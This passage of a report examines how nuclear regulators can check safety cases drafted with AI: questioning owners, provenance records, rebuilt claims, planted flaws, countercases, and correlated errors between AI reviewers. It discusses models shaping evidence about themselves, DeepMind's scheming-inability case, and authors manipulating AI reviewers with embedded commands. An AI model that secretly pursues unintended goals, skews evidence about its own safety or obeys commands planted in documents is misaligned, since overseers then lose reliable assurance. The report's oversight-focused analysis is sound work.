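People also produce misleading safety assessments, as Anthropic's survey of 16 employees showed, so excluding AI from the drafting wouldn't prevent them. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether the answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. A model could prove a mathematical result for its own safety case without much risk, because a separate program can check the proof. Deciding whether a set of tests is enough is a fuzzy task. The two kinds of task overlap, because even running a test involves choices about which behaviour to look for and how to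 interpret it.

Models can also influence the evidence without drafting any of the argument. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's staff made heavy use of an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. If some of that software runs safety tests, a model could help produce the evidence about itself or its successor even when people write the whole risk report, and a rule that covered only drafting would not apply.

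Small risks can also build up if each model helps to assess the next. If there is a 2% chance that a serious flaw gets through at each generation, the chance of at least one getting through in ten generations is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A flawed model would then help to write the safety argument for its successor.

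## How a reviewer can test an argument drafted by AI

Weak safety arguments can now read as well as strong ones, so an inspector has to test them by more than how well they are written. Most of the available checks predate AI drafting. There seem to be no published trials of these checks on AI-drafted nuclear safety cases, so the evidence on how well they work comes mainly from AI safety reviews and scientific publishing.

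### Question the people responsible

The most direct way to find out whether an owner understands its safety case is to pick a claim and ask the people responsible for it to explain it, including what would defeat it, without the text or an AI system. The inspector can then change one of the facts. If the case says that a backup pump starts in 10 seconds, the inspector can ask what happens if it takes 20. The inspector can also ask which other pumps the designers considered and why they rejected them. Someone who has only memorised the text will struggle with these questions.

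A reviewer can't detect an owner's lack of understanding just by reading the safety case, because the case may still be correct and well written. For this reason, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers look for evidence of understanding. Nobody seems to have measured how well questioning owners works, but at THORP, one question about the level gauge's "low" alarm might have exposed the problem years before the leak.

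A dutyholder can defeat this check by choosing who speaks and what they speak about. Suppose the staff can defend 30 of the 40 claims in one part of the case. If the inspector picks five of the 40 at random on the day, there is a 78% chance that the staff can't defend at least one of them, but a dutyholder who picks the five can avoid all ten weak claims. Questioning also won't reveal a mistake the claim's owner sincerely believes, since an engineer can defend a false premise fluently.

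### Record where each part came from

The disclosure of AI use that ONR asks for would be more useful if it listed, for each important passage, inference and analysis, who or what produced it, who checked it, and what they checked. A signature alone doesn't show whether the person who signed checked the reasoning or only the spelling.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), a paper about AI-written software, has a statement of this kind. The author designed the experiments and accepted or rejected every proposed change. An AI model read the cited papers in full, took the notes behind the section on earlier work, wrote the manuscript and audited the numbers. A reviewer can therefore focus on whether the cited papers support what the manuscript takes from them, and on the numbers, because the model audited its own draft.

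These records depend on the dutyholder's honesty, and software can't reliably reconstruct them afterwards. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites research in which detectors often classed reviews as AI-written when people had written them and only polished them with AI. The dutyholder therefore has to keep the records while drafting, for example by saving each version and the instructions that produced it.

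### Rebuild part of the argument from the evidence

To test a claim, an inspector can give the evidence behind it to an engineer who hasn't seen the argument, then compare the engineer's conclusion with the draft. The draft's fluency can't influence the engineer, who also has to open the sources and may discover that one of them doesn't support the claim.

The DeepMind reviewers did something close to this, though it was not a complete rebuild because they had already read DeepMind's argument. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, partly because it lacked the necessary stealth. The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim the argument needed,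 that the model lacked such stealth in real use.

Rebuilding claims is also slow. The whole review took a team of six about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, so an inspector could rebuild only a few claims. And if a dutyholder leaves out an unfavourable test, the second engineer will reach the same wrong conclusion as the first. Inspectors should ask for a list of all the relevant tests, including those the safety case doesn't cite.

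### Plant flaws and count how many reviewers find

To measure how well reviewers find flaws, someone can add known flaws to a copy of the safety case and give it to reviewers who don't know what those flaws are. Suppose the reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws (60%) and 9 real ones. If the real flaws are as hard to find as the planted ones, the case contains about 15 real flaws (9/0.6), and the reviewers missed about 6. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would mean between 11 and 25 real flaws.

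Scientific reviewers have done badly on such tests. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which hundreds of reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* read papers with nine major planted errors. On average they found three or fewer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* mentions a machine learning conference where only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Nuclear inspectors may do much better because they have more time and can demand evidence. But a dutyholder or regulator that has never run such a test doesn't know what share of errors its reviewers catch.

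The result also depends on which flaws the testers choose. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used flaws such as a changed number, a reversed conclusion, and a claim strengthened from "performs comparably" to "consistently surpasses". These flaws contradict something else in the paper under review, so a reviewer can find them by checking for consistency. A test for safety cases should also include flaws that contradict nothing else in the document, such as a fault left out of the analysis or a citation to a real report that doesn't support the claim. Somebody must also make sure that the flawed copy never becomes the working safety case.

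### Ask for the strongest case against safety

Someone other than the author can write a countercase, which the owner of the safety case then has to answer. This gives the countercase's writer a reason to look for what the safety case leaves out.

DeepMind assumed in its argument that a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause severe harm. While looking for counter-examples, the reviewers thought of the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The update got past ordinary controls without anyone hiding it. A model with access to the same kind of system might do similar damage without stealth.

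An owner can undermine this check by commissioning a weak case, or by using AI to produce hundreds of minor objections. Experts may not agree on which objections matter. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports little agreement between two safety experts who judged the quality of AI-generated defeaters (objections to a safety argument). An inspector could ask for the three most serious objections and, for each, a measurement or test that would show whether it is right. That would also help if a persuasive AI system made a safe plant look dangerous.

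### Limit the length and let software look for gaps

A page limit stops authors from using AI to produce more text than reviewers can read. At the 20 pages a day assumed earlier, a reviewer could study a 60-page head document in three days. But authors can evade the limit by moving text into appendices, or meet it by deleting evidence. A limit on the head document is therefore safer than a limit on the whole case.

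Software can check more of the argument if the dutyholder stores it as linked claims and evidence. A simple program can then find claims with no support, evidence linked to no claim, and circular reasoning. For example, one section might contain the claim that a pump needs only yearly maintenance because it is reliable, and another the claim that the pump is reliable because yearly maintenance is enough. The program will find this circle by following the links, even if the two sections are 300 pages apart.

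The program checks only that a link exists, so an author can pass the check by attaching any document to a claim, even an irrelevant one. It also won't detect a hazard that the case omits.

### Regulators' own use of AI

ONR began cautiously, with two exploratory uses of AI listed in a minister's written answer to Parliament (Western, 2025, *Office for Nuclear Regulation*): drafting press releases and other updates, and testing whether AI could simplify guidance. Picca, ONR's innovation lead, later told Hall in *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* that ONR was trying out language models to help inspectors find key information in safety case documents more quickly, and that inspectors would still make the decisions. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) confirms that ONR supports trials of generative AI in its regulatory work, but the project described there was about AI that classifies images,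 for example to sort nuclear waste.

Neither account gives results for the search trial. The main risk is that an inspector won't know what the tool has missed. Suppose 20 documents mention the reactor's shutdown time and the tool finds 18. If one of the other two gives a different time, the inspector may conclude that the case is consistent. ONR could measure how often the tool misses passages by searching for ones whose location it already knows.

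In June, Basia Sall, chief data officer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), made the bolder claim that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Yet in March she had said that most of the agency's uses of AI were still pilots (FedScoop, 2026, *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*). The NRC's main tool, a chatbot called SimplifAI, answers employees' questions from the agency's own documents.

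AI may well have saved time, but the NRC was also changing its procedures. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) found that measures such as reviewing several parts of an application in parallel had already cut up to eight months from construction permit schedules. The NRC has also adopted a quicker way to ask applicants to confirm information. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of these changes, the NRC would need to compare similar applications reviewed with and without AI.

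Faster reviews may also be less thorough. Sall told MeriTalk that AI could help the NRC meet demand "without sacrificing rigor". The agency could test this by planting flaws in an old application and having two groups review it, only one of them with the AI tools.

### How well language models review

*LLMs as Judges* tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) as reviewers of four assurance cases: two for automotive systems, one for a medical pump and one for messaging software. The researchers used four review criteria and three styles of instruction, and ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

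The models rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average ratings looked similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they agreed on individual ratings about as often as they would by chance. The agreement score ranged from -0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

There was no answer key, so the study can't show what share of the flaws the models found. One of the researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were. Step-by-step instructions made the reviews much more informative. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the medical pump's safety case gave no support for the claim that the danger of an overdose had been dealt with. A simple program could have found the same gap. The models also referred to nonexistent parts of the cases and, when asked to list all the duplicate labels, missed some, though ordinary software does this task perfectly.

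Newer studies check reviews against a list of known errors, but they use scientific papers rather than safety cases. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which, in Dallas's view, are often the most serious shortcomings in a nuclear submission. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how many a reviewer would face after pooling the systems' findings.

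AI tools differ greatly in how well they find errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest planted errors, while two reviewing models caught less than 3% of planted errors overall. *PRISM* (2026) found that one AI reviewer identified 64% of the critical flaws in a pooled list, compared with 31% for human reviews. About 4% of the flaws it raised were invalid, compared with 16% for another AI reviewer. Instructions also affect how well a model finds errors. *FLAWS* (2025) cites earlier research in which models found flaws poorly when asked for a general review but did better when asked specifically for errors.

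These results justify using AI as an extra reviewer, but they don't show that it could replace a human reviewer, particularly for finding what a safety case leaves out.

### When two checkers miss the same flaw

Suppose a safety case has 100 flaws and two checkers each miss 20 of them. If their errors are independent, the second checker misses 20% of the 20 flaws that the first one missed, so 4 flaws get past both. If they both miss the same flaws, all 20 get past both.

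Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the flaws, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both miss 20%, this comes to 4% + 16% × ρ:

| Correlation between errors | Flaws that both miss, out of 100 |
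|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 |
| 0.26 | About 8 |
| 0.36 | About 10 |
| 1 (same blind spots) | 20 |

The two middle rows use correlations from a study in which Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false statements. On one measure, based on the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In this example, using checkers from different families would therefore catch about two more flaws. Greater accuracy could help more. If each checker missed 15 flaws instead of 20, about 7 would get past both, even at a correlation of 0.36.

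In the experiments, mixing model families made little consistent difference. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% on the measure used here, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% on another.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either, because their mistakes are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent ones. The correlation may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models and for models from the same developer.

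Litvak's results are more encouraging, since pooling the systems reduced missed errors from 29 to 7. But Litvak's systems searched whole papers for errors instead of judging fixed statements, and a system that looks at a different page can find something new even if it reasons in much the same way as the others.

### Making an AI reviewer more independent

A dutyholder might use one model to draft a safety case and another to review it. Choosing a second model from a different developer is a sensible start, but the evidence suggests that it isn't enough. The second model should also have the original test reports, because it can't detect that the first model left one out if it has only the finished argument. It should work out its own answer before it reads the draft.

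Someone other than the author should choose the reviewing model and write its instructions. If the dutyholder does both, it can keep changing the model or the instructions until the argument passes. *FLAWS* cites research showing that authors can easily manipulate AI reviewers, so the instructions should also tell the model to ignore any commands in the safety case.

For some steps, the best second check is a calculation or measurement rather than a language model's review. A reviewer can check a temperature with a separate calculation, or use a stopwatch to check how long a pump takes to start. These methods have their own errors, but they are unlikely to be the errors a language model makes.

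The dutyholder can measure how much independence remains between the drafting and reviewing models by planting 100 flaws in a copy of the safety case and having both models review it. If each model misses 20 flaws and 12 of these are the same, the overlap is three times the 4 expected if their misses were independent, and the correlation is 0.5. The test should use the same model that drafted the case, because the reviewer needs to catch the flaws that model misses.

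A reviewer can instead look for contradictions, which requires no answer key but misses some shared errors. Two models share an error if each accepts both that a pump starts in under 30 seconds and that it takes 30 seconds or more. But this check misses the error if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

### A worked review

Suppose an AI system drafts the following argument for a power station's safety case. The argument is about the pond that cools used fuel after it leaves the reactor.

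1. The pond holds 1,000 tonnes of water at 30°C.
2. The used fuel gives off 2 megawatts of heat.
3. If the cooling system fails, the water will take about 41 hours to reach boiling point.
4. Staff can connect a portable cooling system within 12 hours.
5. Staff can therefore restore cooling before the water boils, with about 29 hours to spare.

The arithmetic is right, and every figure comes from a real report. But the report on heat says the fuel gives off 2 megawatts after a normal refuelling, when staff move about a third of the reactor's fuel into the pond, and 8 megawatts when they unload all of it for an inspection. The AI system used the first figure and left out the condition. At 8 megawatts, the water would boil in about 10 hours, before the portable system was ready.

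| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Software that looks for gaps | Finds nothing, because every claim has a reference |
| AI review of the text alone | Confirms the arithmetic |
| Record of origin | Shows that the AI system chose the heat figure and that an engineer checked only the arithmetic |
| Questioning the owner | Exposes the flaw if the inspector asks when the fuel would give off more heat and someone knows the answer |
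| Strongest case against safety | Probably exposes the flaw, because its author would look for the fastest way to boil the water |
| Rebuilding from the evidence | Exposes the flaw, because the second engineer has to choose between two heat figures |
| Planted flaws | Don't expose this flaw, but show how often reviewers miss a dropped condition |
| Page limit | Doesn't help |

Rebuilding is the most reliable check here, provided the engineer receives the whole heat report and not an AI summary. An AI reviewer could also catch the flaw if it were told to compare each figure with its source. The record of origin gives the inspector a good reason to choose this claim for rebuilding, but it doesn't expose the flaw.

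The dutyholder then has to decide what to do. It could have the portable system connected before staff unload all the fuel. The water takes 12 hours to boil at about 6.8 megawatts, so the dutyholder could also set a limit comfortably below that and wait for the fuel to cool to it. Meanwhile, the inspector should check the other figures that the AI system took from reports, in case it left out their conditions too.
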